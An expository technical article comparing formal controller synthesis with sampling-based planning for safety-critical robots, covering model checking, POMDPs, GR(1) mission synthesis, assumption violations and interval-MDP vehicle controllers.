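# Formal guarantees and sampling-based policies in safety-critical autonomous control

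## Synthesised and sampled controllers, and what a guarantee means

A warehouse robot, a self-driving car and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system all run a controller, a rule that picks the machine's next action from the information available about its situation. When the machine could hurt someone, engineers have two broad ways to get a controller. In formal synthesis, a program takes a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and a precise statement of what the machine must do, then computes a controller and a proof that it complies. Researchers call this controller correct by construction because the proof comes from the way the program computed it. In a sampling-based method, a program simulates many possible futures and chooses the actions that turned out well.

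*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sampling, which scales well but gives no guarantee before deployment, and formal synthesis, which gives a guarantee but generally fails on models of realistic size. "Guarantee" covers several different promises, and formal methods fail for at least two unrelated reasons.

### Models, policies and specifications

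A model lists the states that the machine and its surroundings can be in, the actions the machine can take, and the states that may follow each action. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) sorts models by how much information they give about the outcomes of an action. In a deterministic model, every action has one outcome. A non-deterministic model gives a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, which suits a robot among people who may walk in any direction. A stochastic model assigns a probability to each outcome. A policy, which here means the same as a controller, determines which action the machine takes in each situation.

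A specification defines what counts as good behaviour. Take a robot that has to cross a floor with an open stairwell to reach a charging dock. "Never enter the stairwell" is a safety specification, and "eventually arrive at the dock" is a reachability specification. Neither is enough alone, because a robot that never moves satisfies the first, and a robot that goes through the stairwell to reach the dock satisfies the second. Practical tasks therefore often combine the two in a reach-avoid specification, which has several variants. Chakraborty and colleagues require the robot to avoid bad states until it reaches a good one, whereas Yin and colleagues require it to reach the goal and avoid bad states for all time, which is a stronger requirement if the robot could still fall into the stairwell after reaching the dock. Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation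 for statements about order and time.

### Value iteration on three states

The standard stochastic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of moving to each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

Suppose the robot has three states: start, dock and crashed. From the start it can take a short route, which ends at the dock with probability 0.98 and in a crash with probability 0.02. It can instead take a detour through a door. With probability 0.5 the door is shut and the robot returns to the start, with probability 0.48 it reaches the dock, and with probability 0.02 it crashes. What is the highest probability of reaching the dock that any policy can achieve?

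Value iteration answers this by giving each state a number and improving the numbers in sweeps. The dock gets 1, the crashed state gets 0, and the start begins at 0. Each sweep then applies one rule to every undecided state s:

new value of s = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) × old value of s′

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states s′. In the first sweep the short route scores 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98 and the detour scores 0.48, so the start gets 0.98. In the second sweep the detour improves to 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.97, the short route still scores 0.98, and nothing changes any more. This is model checking in miniature. The program has considered every policy, and it returns exactly 0.98 together with the policy that achieves it.

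The sweeps do not always reach the exact answer, though. If the short route is closed, they give 0.48, 0.72, 0.84, 0.90 and so on, approaching 0.96 without reaching it. A tool therefore needs a stopping rule, and it usually stops when a sweep changes no value by more than some small ε. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) showed that the result can then be wrong by much more than ε. On a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with ε set to one in a million, because each sweep changed the values very little but many more sweeps were needed.

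Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence downwards from 1. For the detour, this sequence gives 0.98, 0.97, 0.965 and 0.9625, so after four sweeps the true value provably lies between 0.90 and 0.9625. The tool stops only when the gap between the bounds is small enough. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration produced a correct answer after roughly 300,000 sweeps.

Stopping too early is one of several ways a proof tool can be wrong. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list ordinary programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party solvers. Their remedy is a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For the three-state robot, checking that no policy beats 0.98 takes one application of the rule above. Putting in 0.98 for the start gives a result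 that does not exceed 0.98, and a classical fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true value does not exceed it either. Certificates for lower bounds need a little more. They proved their checking program correct in a proof assistant and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

### What a hundred trials show

If an engineer runs 100 independent simulations of the short route, which crashes 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no crashes is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Simulation can also rank the routes wrongly. The detour crashes 4% of the time in the long run, twice as often as the short route, but if the engineer simulates each route 100 times, the detour will show fewer crashes about one time in seven.

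The same thing happens with realistic robot software. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, modelled five robots crossing each other's paths on a 50 × 50 grid and ran the corresponding control code in simulation. In one set-up, all five robots had the same speed and waiting time, so they tended to reach intersections together. The model checker found a collision after exploring 6,816 states, but three of the five simulated runs ended without one. Five runs are very few, and serious testing would use more, but the model checker's result did not depend on the timing of any particular run.

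### Four kinds of promise

The word "guarantee" can stand for any of the following.

| Promise | What it asserts | For the three-state robot |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | Every run that the model allows satisfies the specification | Impossible for a trip to the dock: both routes can crash |
| Exact probability on a model | The specification holds with a computed probability | The short route reaches the dock with probability 0.98 |
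| Statistical bound | The failure probability is below some figure, with a stated confidence | After 100 clean trials: below about 3%, with 95% confidence |
| Convergence in the limit | The answer approaches the best one as the number of samples grows without end | A sampler that compares routes for long enough will settle on the short one |

A worst-case proof treats the environment as an adversary. In the formulation of Yin and colleagues, the system is safe whatever the environment does, so the proof doesn't depend on how likely each of the environment's actions is. However, no such proof is possible if even one harmful outcome can occur, however unlikely. This is why much work on stochastic models instead proves safety with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

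The confidence level in a statistical bound adds a second layer of chance. The 95% refers to the procedure. An engineer who used it repeatedly would announce a false bound at most one time in twenty, and nothing in a particular run of clean trials shows whether its bound is false. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that statistical model checking, the systematic version of this approach, works particularly well on models without non-deterministic choices and for properties over a finite period. A non-deterministic choice lists possible outcomes without probabilities, so a simulator needs some other way to pick one and may never pick the worst.

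Convergence in the limit is the weakest of the four for anyone about to switch on a robot. Chakraborty and colleagues say that DESPOT, a tree-search planner that samples futures while the robot runs, finds an optimal action with high probability if it has sufficient time. But a moving robot has a fixed time to act, and convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee how good the planner's answer will be when that time is up.

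All of these guarantees are about a model and a specification. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) states that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system. If a wet floor raises the crash probability of the short route to 0.05, the figure of 0.98 is still proved, but only for a dry floor. Simulated trials have the same limitation, since a simulator is also a model.

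A small modelling error can matter a lot, depending on the problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the win probability a player can guarantee against the least favourable die drops to 0.43, while the most favourable die raises it to 0.80. A proof can allow for such ranges, as this one does, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker.

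Specifications can also be flawed, for example when their rules conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that Singapore's driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and forbid them to cross a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line and the lane is too narrow, no synthesis method can satisfy both rules.

### State explosion

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) states that model checking an MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. However, that size grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. For example, one robot on a floor of 10 × 10 cells has 100 possible positions, and each additional robot multiplies the number of joint positions by 100, so five robots have 10 billion. Adding a battery gauge with ten levels to each of the five multiplies the number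 of states by another 100,000.

*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), on a long-lived family of verification tools, puts the largest state spaces that tools can now generate by listing every state at the order of ten billion (10^10) states. (The first realistic one had 74 states and at first took many hours.) Ordinary hardware reaches its limit much sooner. In the experiments of Trinh and colleagues, safe set-ups with five robots had between about 16,000 and 21,000 reachable states, and the checker finished one of them in half a second. Ten robots on a larger grid, with their paths confined to a 50 × 50 part of it, produced 434,615 states and over two million transitions. With longer paths or more robots, the checker ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes, largely because the model stored each robot's whole planned path as part of the state.

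Tools can reduce the size of the models they check. Storm can merge states that behave identically, which cut the board game's 22,469 states by 95%. It can also store the model as a decision diagram, a compressed graph, which needed 946 nodes to represent 44,954 transitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers used such diagrams to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10^10 states. But the savings depend on regularity in the model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that pruning can bring dramatic reductions on systems with the right structure without fundamentally solving the problem of scale. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) still describes the size of the state space as the long-standing bottleneck, with performance dropping sharply once a model no longer fits in memory.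 Continuous quantities such as position and speed add to the difficulty, because a tool that divides each one into intervals multiplies the number of cells with every new dimension. The tool competition described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) provides simplified versions of its benchmarks for tools that cannot handle the originals.

A sampler avoids nearly all of this because, to simulate a run, it needs only the current state and a way to draw the next one, and never has to list the rest. The statistical bound in the table doesn't depend on the model's size either, so 100 trials without a crash put the crash probability below 3% whether the model has three states or 10^30. Sampling does need more runs as the event being checked becomes rarer. *AS2FM* (2025), which brings statistical model checking to robot software, acknowledges that its method scales better than an exhaustive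 search but may miss rare cases.

### The case for proofs and the case for sampling

Certification is mostly concerned with rare cases. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie technical standards for safety-critical systems. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below one in a million, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure, and would have to start again after any change to the design. A model checker can compute such a probability directly if the model is small enough.

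Testing also tends to miss faults that arise between components. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three parts: a path planner, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path and came near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit pushed the car off its path and towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each part worked as intended, and the failure appeared only under a particular combination of circumstances.

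Another reason to want the proof before deployment is that an assessor has no finished controller to examine when a planner computes each action in the field. Chakraborty and colleagues add that such a planner may find no acceptable action, or find one too late.

Roboticists also have good reasons to sample. First, sampling works on problems where formal synthesis produces nothing. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's recent progress to methods that improve with more data and computing power, which have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge built in by hand. The same survey reports that learned policies are hard to interpret and often fail in conditions unlike those of their training. Second, building a formal model is laborious and risky. Trinh and colleagues wrote their model and robot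 code, and kept the two consistent, by hand, a process they call error-prone. An exact answer about a crude model may be worth less than an approximate answer about a detailed simulator, and engineers often have to judge which of the two they have.

Synthesised policies have worked outside the laboratory. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly ran model checking inside their control software, and underwater vehicles whose computed policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. These successes suggest that proofs are useful mainly where designers can keep the model small, for instance by planning over a map of places and leaving motor control to other software.

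### Finding a controller and checking one

Everything so far assumes that the controller can observe its current state, which few robots can do. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations, and the controller receives the one for the current state instead of the state itself. Chakraborty and colleagues use a robot on a grid of 4 × 3 cells that can sense only the colour of the cell it stands on. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put.

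Because many cells share a colour, the robot can only have a belief, which is a probability for each state given its past observations and actions. If it starts at the left end of a row of a single colour and orders three moves to the right, its belief assigns probability 0.729 to the far end, 0.243 to one cell short of it, 0.027 to two cells short, and 0.001 to the start. An ideal policy would choose each action based on the belief, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

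A finite-state controller needs only a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation together determine the action and the next node. For the grid, Chakraborty and colleagues give a four-node controller that counts three moves to the right, then moves the robot up and down forever between two safe cells of different colours. With probability 0.9³ = 0.729, all three moves succeed and the robot stays safe from then on.

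*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy has a success probability above a given threshold, such as 0.75. The result covers the avoidance of bad states and extends to approximate versions of the problem. This obstacle is separate from state explosion, and more memory does not remove it. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that threshold problems for rewards remain undecidable even with a single observation, when the robot is in effect blind and a deterministic policy is just a fixed list of commands. The proof encodes an arbitrary computer program in the POMDP so that deciding the threshold problem would also decide whether the program halts.

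Undecidability means that no method works in every case, but particular cases can still be easy. In a version of the board game where some fruit disappears before play begins, unseen by the player, Storm determined that the best achievable win probability is 0.660, compared with 0.666 for a player who sees everything.

Checking a given controller takes only polynomial time in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. Fixing the controller removes all choice from the model and leaves an ordinary Markov chain, whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a memory node. The grid has 12 cells and the controller has four nodes, so the chain has 48 states, and solving a small system of linear equations gives its probability of staying safe.

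Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy exceeds a safety threshold, some finite-state controller exceeds it too. A program could therefore check every controller with one node, then every controller with two, and so on. It would eventually find a good controller if one exists, but would run forever otherwise. In practice there are too many controllers to check this way. For a robot on twelve cells, with four directions of movement and three colours, there are 16^12, or about 280 trillion, controllers with four nodes. A useful method needs a good way to guess which controllers to check. The guesses can come from a sampler that comes with no guarantee, because the check is the same wherever the controller came from.

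## Robot missions synthesised from temporal logic

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas showed how to turn a written mission into a controller that reacts to what the robot senses. In their earlier work, the robot followed a fixed plan, such as a tour of several rooms, whatever happened along the way. The 2009 method handles missions like "search these rooms, and stay with the person once you find him". It comes with a worst-case proof that the robot completes the mission in every environment that obeys a set of written assumptions.

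### Writing the mission

The mission language is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of steps, and at each step every proposition on a finite list is either true or false. Some propositions describe the robot, such as "the robot is in region 5" or "the camera is on". Others describe its sensor readings. A formula combines these propositions using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time.

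| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | The camera is on at the next step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | The robot stays in the lobby until the lift arrives |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | The robot reaches the dock |
| □φ (always) | φ holds at every step | The robot is never in the stairwell |
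| □◇φ (infinitely often) | However late it is, φ will hold again | The robot keeps returning to region 5 |

In the running example of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot moves through 12 regions, looking for someone called Nemo in four of them. If it finds him, it must stay where it is and turn its camera on. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. For region 5, the search requirement is □◇(r5 ∨ sNemo), where r5 means the robot is in region 5 and sNemo means it sees Nemo. The "or" lets the robot stop searching once it has found him. The assumptions are that the robot does not see Nemo at the start and that the sensor reading can change only in the four search regions.

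The complete formula has the form "assumptions → guarantees". Each side may contain a condition on the first step, rules relating one step to the next, and a list of □◇ goals. This fragment of temporal logic is called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. It cannot directly express ◇□φ, which requires φ to become true at some unknown time and remain true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues considered this a minor limitation because most of the robot tasks they encountered fitted the format.

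### A game with a door

A program computes the controller by treating the mission as a game between the robot and an environment, meaning everything the robot does not control. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values, within the assumptions, and the robot then makes a permitted move. The robot wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that wins against every environment the assumptions allow, and that strategy is the controller.

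A robot moves between two rooms joined by a door that other people may open and shut. A state consists of the robot's room and whether the door is open, so there are four states: (1, open), (1, shut), (2, open) and (2, shut). In each round, people first decide whether the door is open or shut. The robot then stays where it is or, if the door is open, goes through. Its first task is to get to room 2.

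The program looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can force a win. It starts with the two states in room 2 and adds every state from which the robot can respond to any door setting by moving into the set. This resembles value iteration, but uses the worst environment move instead of averaging over outcomes. From (1, open), people can shut the door and leave the robot in room 1, and from (1, shut) they can keep it shut. This step therefore adds no states, so the set has reached a fixed point, and a robot that starts in room 1 is not guaranteed ever to leave that room.

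Adding the assumption □◇open, which means that people may shut the door but never permanently, gives the program a second rule that lets the robot wait. A group of states with the door shut also counts as winning if, whatever people do, the robot can either remain in the group or move to a state already known to be winning. The assumption rules out remaining there forever, because the door would then never open again. The state (1, shut) qualifies on its own, because the robot goes through if the door opens and otherwise stays in (1, shut). The next sweep adds (1, open), because the robot goes through if the door stays open and is in the winning state (1, shut) if somebody shuts it. All four states are now in the winning region.

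A patrol, in which the robot must visit both rooms infinitely often, is a little harder because the robot has to reach room 2 in a state from which it can get back. An outer loop therefore starts with all four states and takes the goals in turn. For each goal, it discards any state from which the robot cannot reach that goal in a state the loop has kept. It stops when a full pass discards nothing. With the assumption about the door, the loop keeps all four states. Without it, the loop first discards the states in room 1, because the robot may never reach room 2, and then the states in room 2, because no states in room 1 remain for the robot to return to. The patrol controller must also store which room to visit next.

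Failed synthesis can expose a mistake in the mission. Kress-Gazit and colleagues specified a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points in a space of 35 regions. The robot had to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, and any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat. It was also forbidden to herd a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same moment, no move obeyed all three rules, so the program returned no controller. The team amended the cat rule to exclude cases where a dog was in sight. A programmer writing the same behaviour by hand could easily have missed that conflict.

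The synthesised controller is a finite automaton that only chooses regions and actions. To move the robot, Kress-Gazit and colleagues attached a motion controller to each step between regions. Each motion controller drives the robot from any point in a convex polygon into the neighbouring polygon without entering a third. Their robot could move in any direction at any moment. The proof applies to a car-like robot only if that robot has motion controllers with the same property. For more complicated vehicles, designers often have to divide the continuous motion into a fine grid.

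### How large a mission can be

For unrestricted LTL, synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For scale, 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain where the two exponentials come from. Translating a formula into an automaton that recognises the sequences satisfying it can cause the first. That automaton may be non-deterministic, which means that for ◇□φ, it in effect guesses the moment from which φ will hold forever. A controller facing an unpredictable environment can't rely on such guesses, and removing them can cause the second exponential.

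GR(1) synthesis avoids building this automaton and solves the game directly on the values of the propositions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give its running time as O(n³), where n is the number of states. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) calls GR(1) synthesis polynomial, whereas *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it singly exponential. Both are right, because the first measures running time against the number of states and the second against the size of the specification. Thirty Boolean variables give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, states. Each additional variable doubles that number and multiplies the cubic bound by eight.

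The herding mission is small by this measure. With 35 regions, three animal sensors and three herding actions, it has at most 35 × 8 × 8 = 2,240 combinations, and the rules exclude some of them. In 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues could generate an automaton with a few hundred states in seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour on a desktop computer. They expected symbolic representations, which handle whole sets of states at once, to work for larger problems.

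In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray proposed splitting the task into a sequence of short problems instead of solving one long one. Their example is a car that has to drive along a road divided into three lanes and L columns of cells. The car computes a strategy for the next few cells, carries out the first part, moves the horizon forward one step and computes again.

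Using a small window of the road can greatly reduce the number of combinations of obstacle map and car position. Suppose the road has 20 columns and any of its 60 cells may contain an obstacle. There are then 2^60, or about 10^18, possible obstacle maps, and the car can be in any of 60 cells on each. A window of three columns has nine cells and 512 maps, which makes 4,608 combinations.

Short strategies that each succeed may still fail to complete the journey. A car that looks three columns ahead could choose a lane that is a dead end in the fourth. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray therefore gave conditions under which the short strategies together satisfy the original specification. In outline, each strategy must bring the car to a state closer to the destination and preserve a condition that guarantees the next short problem has a solution. The method suits a road, which has a natural direction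 of progress. An engineer may not find a useful way to split a mission that lacks such an order.

### What current tools solve

Full LTL synthesis is also more practical than its worst-case complexity suggests. Developers compare their tools in SYNTCOMP, an annual competition. In its LTL track, a tool must produce a controller, usually as a digital circuit, or report that none exists. The 2025 benchmark set contains almost 1,600 specifications.

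| Tool | Instances solved | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 1,297 of 1,586 | SYNTCOMP 2025, winner |
| SemML, first version | 1,295 of 1,586 | SYNTCOMP 2025, runner-up |
| Strix | 1,330 of 1,585 | Later comparison, circuits, 30 minutes each |
| SemML 2.0 | 1,375 of 1,585 | Later comparison, circuits, 30 minutes each |
| GPT-5.5 with a model checker | 1,467 of 1,586 | Up to three attempts, 10-minute limit on checking |

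The competition results come from *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which gives the limits as 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory per instance. The later comparison comes from *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), which instead gives the competition's time limit as 30 minutes. Small differences between the tools can be significant, because most of the benchmarks don't distinguish between them. Křetínský and colleagues found that every tool they tested solved 924 of the instances in under ten seconds, and that none solved another 128 within half an hour.

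SemML avoids much of the doubly exponential computation by building the automaton piece by piece and checking whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. It uses a machine-learning model to choose which part to build next. A bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

The language-model approach relies even more heavily on checking. In *Natural Synthesis*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If it concludes that no circuit can work, it writes an opposing environment strategy instead. The model checker nuXmv then proves the answer correct or finds a counterexample, which GPT-5.5 uses to repair the answer. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 instances at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair, but only 123 with its reasoning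 switched off.

Earlier models did much worse. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), ltlsynt solved 396 of 433 benchmarks within ten minutes each, including 143 that none of the language-model set-ups, which included GPT-5, could solve. *Natural Synthesis* attributes its better results partly to the counterexamples and larger reasoning budgets. The guarantee is as strong as SemML's for every instance that passes the check, but if an instance fails, the engineer gets no controller and doesn't learn whether one exists.

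These benchmarks are not a sample of robot missions, and robotics researchers often use dedicated GR(1) tools. Two of these tools still appear in papers from September 2026: *Realizability Is Not Enough* uses slugs, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* uses Spectra. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (2022) used a third, TuLiP, to produce driving manoeuvres.

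### When an assumption fails

The formula "assumptions → guarantees" is true whenever the assumptions are false, so proving a controller correct for it guarantees nothing about its behaviour in an environment that breaks them. If the robot looking for Nemo senses him in region 9, where the assumptions rule him out, its automaton has no transition to follow. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that execution will most likely halt in such cases, and may also halt if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. They also assume perfect sensors, so a single false detection in the wrong region has the same effect. Halting may be acceptable for a slow indoor robot but dangerous for a car in traffic.

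*Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* describes GR(1) controllers as able to react only to "known" unknowns. An engineer can weaken the assumptions to cover more events, but if they are too weak, no controller exists. In the two-room patrol, this happens when the engineer drops the assumption about the door.

A controller can also satisfy the formula by making an assumption false. If the patrolling robot has an arm that can hold the door shut, it can keep the door closed forever. This violates the assumption □◇open, which makes the whole formula true, so the robot never has to patrol. *Realizability Is Not Enough* applies a test called well-separation, which checks whether the robot has any strategy that forces a violation of the assumptions. Other approaches synthesise only controllers that always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions.

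*INPROVF* (2025), which uses large language models to repair robot controllers after violations, defines a violation by the current sensor values, the robot's current state and the next sensor values. A monitor can therefore detect a breach of a step-to-step rule as soon as it happens. It cannot do this for assumptions of the form □◇, which require something to happen infinitely often. A door that has been shut for an hour may still open in the next minute, so no finite observation shows that □◇open has failed. The robot keeps waiting, and its controller is still formally correct.

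Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, respond to detectable violations by repairing the specification while the system runs. They use the specification to compute a shield, a component that overrides a learned policy's unsafe actions. One test case is a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step, and if there is methane, it must be off at the next step to avoid an explosion. The original specification is realizable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

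If they occur together, a monitor detects the violation and the system pauses normal operation. A learning program then weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened, and Spectra checks whether the weaker specification is still realizable. If it is, Spectra computes a new controller. If it isn't, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees as well. In the pump example, the program has to weaken the guarantees to some extent once the assumption is gone, because the pump can't be on and off at the same step.

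In tests on the mine and the Atari game Seaquest, Georgescu and colleagues report that learned policies with the adaptive shield obeyed the logical rules perfectly and earned close to the best possible reward. After a repair, however, the rules they obey are the repaired ones. The method tries to weaken the rules as little as possible, and people can read the changes. Logic alone can't determine whether a flood is better than an explosion, so an engineer would want to settle such priorities in advance. The repair also starts only after the unexpected event, and it requires a system that can pause safely.

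### Sampling for temporal goals

The rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a common sampling-based planner, repeatedly picks a random point in the space of robot positions and tries to extend a tree of feasible motions towards it. This works well even for robots with many joints, which have too many possible positions to divide into cells.

A planner with a temporal goal also has to track how much of the mission each branch has completed. Tumova and colleagues describe the usual method, which pairs each point in the tree with a state of the automaton for the LTL formula. A branch that has visited the kitchen has a different automaton state from one that has not, even if both end at the same spot. If the mission has an end, the planner stops when a branch completes it. An endless patrol needs a loop the robot can repeat forever, and a tree contains no loops, so planners for such missions grow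 a graph instead. *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2009) presented an early method for computing control programs that provably satisfy temporal-logic specifications. *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (Bhatia, Maly and colleagues, 2011) combined two planners. The first chooses a sequence of regions that would satisfy the mission, and the second samples motions through them using the robot's dynamics. The first then revises the sequence according to how well the exploration is going.

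Any path found this way satisfies the formula on the planner's model, because the automaton accepts it, but the planner may not find one. The usual guarantee is probabilistic completeness, which means that if a suitable path exists, the probability of having found one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If no such path exists, the planner may search forever, whereas GR(1) synthesis finishes and reports that the mission is unrealizable.

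The result is also weaker than a synthesised controller. In the basic problem that Tumova and colleagues set out, the planner looks for a single path through a fixed map. Given the two rooms with the door open, it would quickly find a patrol route. If somebody then shut the door, the robot would have to plan again, while the GR(1) controller already includes waiting as the response.

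## IMPaCT: a vehicle model divided into a grid

Kress-Gazit and colleagues could plan on a map of regions because their robot could move in any direction. A car can't slide sideways, and random disturbances can push it off course, so a proof about a car has to cover its exact position, its heading and the disturbances to both. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, from a 2025 competition for tools that handle random disturbances, includes a small vehicle of this kind. The tool IMPaCT computed a controller for it in under an hour on a desktop computer.

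The vehicle's state consists of two position coordinates, each between −5 and 5, and a heading between −3.4 and 3.4 radians. Ten times a second, the controller sets a speed between −1 and 4 and a steering angle between −0.4 and 0.4 radians. The vehicle must reach a target region in the upper left of the area without entering a narrow strip along the target's lower edge. It has unlimited time, but leaving the area counts as failure.

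At each step, random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.82 shifts each position coordinate, while driving at top speed moves the vehicle only about 0.4. Noise with the same standard deviation in radians, about 47 degrees, also changes the vehicle's heading. No road car behaves like this, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing tools than for judging whether a real car is safe.

### Bounding the transition probabilities

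IMPaCT divides the three variables into a grid of 21 × 21 × 18 = 7,938 cells, each 0.5 wide in both coordinates and 0.4 radians wide in heading. It also restricts the controller to six speeds and five steering angles, which give 30 combined inputs.

The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the vehicle is. Suppose the vehicle is standing still and its first coordinate is between 0.75 and 1.25. The probability that noise moves this coordinate into the next interval, from 1.25 to 1.75, is 0.16 if the vehicle starts at 0.75 and 0.23 if it starts at 1.25. IMPaCT therefore stores the smallest and largest probability for every combination of starting cell, input and destination cell. The result is an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number.

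A simpler method treats every vehicle in a cell as if it were at the centre, which produces an ordinary MDP. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) gives a bound on the resulting error that is proportional to the cell size and the number of steps, so the bound is infinite for a task without a deadline. Intervals avoid this problem because the true probability lies within the stored range at every step. A controller will succeed on the original model at least as often as it does against the worst values in those ranges.

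When the vehicle is moving, its heading affects both coordinates, so IMPaCT has to search each cell numerically for the smallest and largest probabilities. By default it uses a variant of the Nelder–Mead method, a local search that isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum. If the search misses the minimum, the stored lower bound is too high, and the controller's guarantee may be too high as well. The error is probably small for smooth noise and small cells, but the proof depends on the bounds being correct.

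### Interval iteration against the worst case

Suppose that, for one cell and one input, the vehicle has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 of reaching the target, between 0.1 and 0.2 of entering the forbidden strip, and between 0.2 and 0.4 of staying in the cell. The actual probabilities must add up to 1. To find the worst case, the program starts from the three lower bounds, which add up to 0.8, and assigns the remaining 0.2 to the worst destinations first. The strip receives 0.1, which brings it to its maximum, and the current cell receives the other 0.1. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.5 for the target, 0.2 for the strip and 0.3 for staying in the cell.

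If v is the guaranteed probability of success from this cell, then v = 0.5 + 0.3v, so v is about 0.714. Interval iteration approaches this value from below and above. Its first three sweeps give 0.5, 0.65 and 0.695 from below, and 0.8, 0.74 and 0.722 from above. IMPaCT stops when the two sequences differ by no more than one millionth. If there are several inputs, it repeats this calculation for each and keeps the input with the highest guaranteed probability.

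The program then repeats the calculation for the chosen controller with the most favourable probabilities, which here are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They give v = 0.7 + 0.2v, so v = 0.875. The controller's real probability of success is between 0.714 and 0.875. Smaller cells usually narrow this range, but more sweeps won't, because the range comes from uncertainty about where the vehicle is within its cell.

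Assigning the probability in order of value is also much faster than solving a general optimisation problem for each cell. On a large server, it cut Wooding and Lavaei's synthesis time for the vehicle from 3.69 hours to 286 seconds.

The two sequences can fail to meet if the vehicle can get stuck in a cell outside the target, because the lower value for that cell stays at 0 and the upper value stays at 1. According to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, such cells are why IMPaCT needed 691 seconds to synthesise one of two controllers for a package-delivery robot; the other took 20 seconds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a remedy that identifies, before the sweeps begin, the states where success is certain or impossible and fixes their values at 1 and 0.

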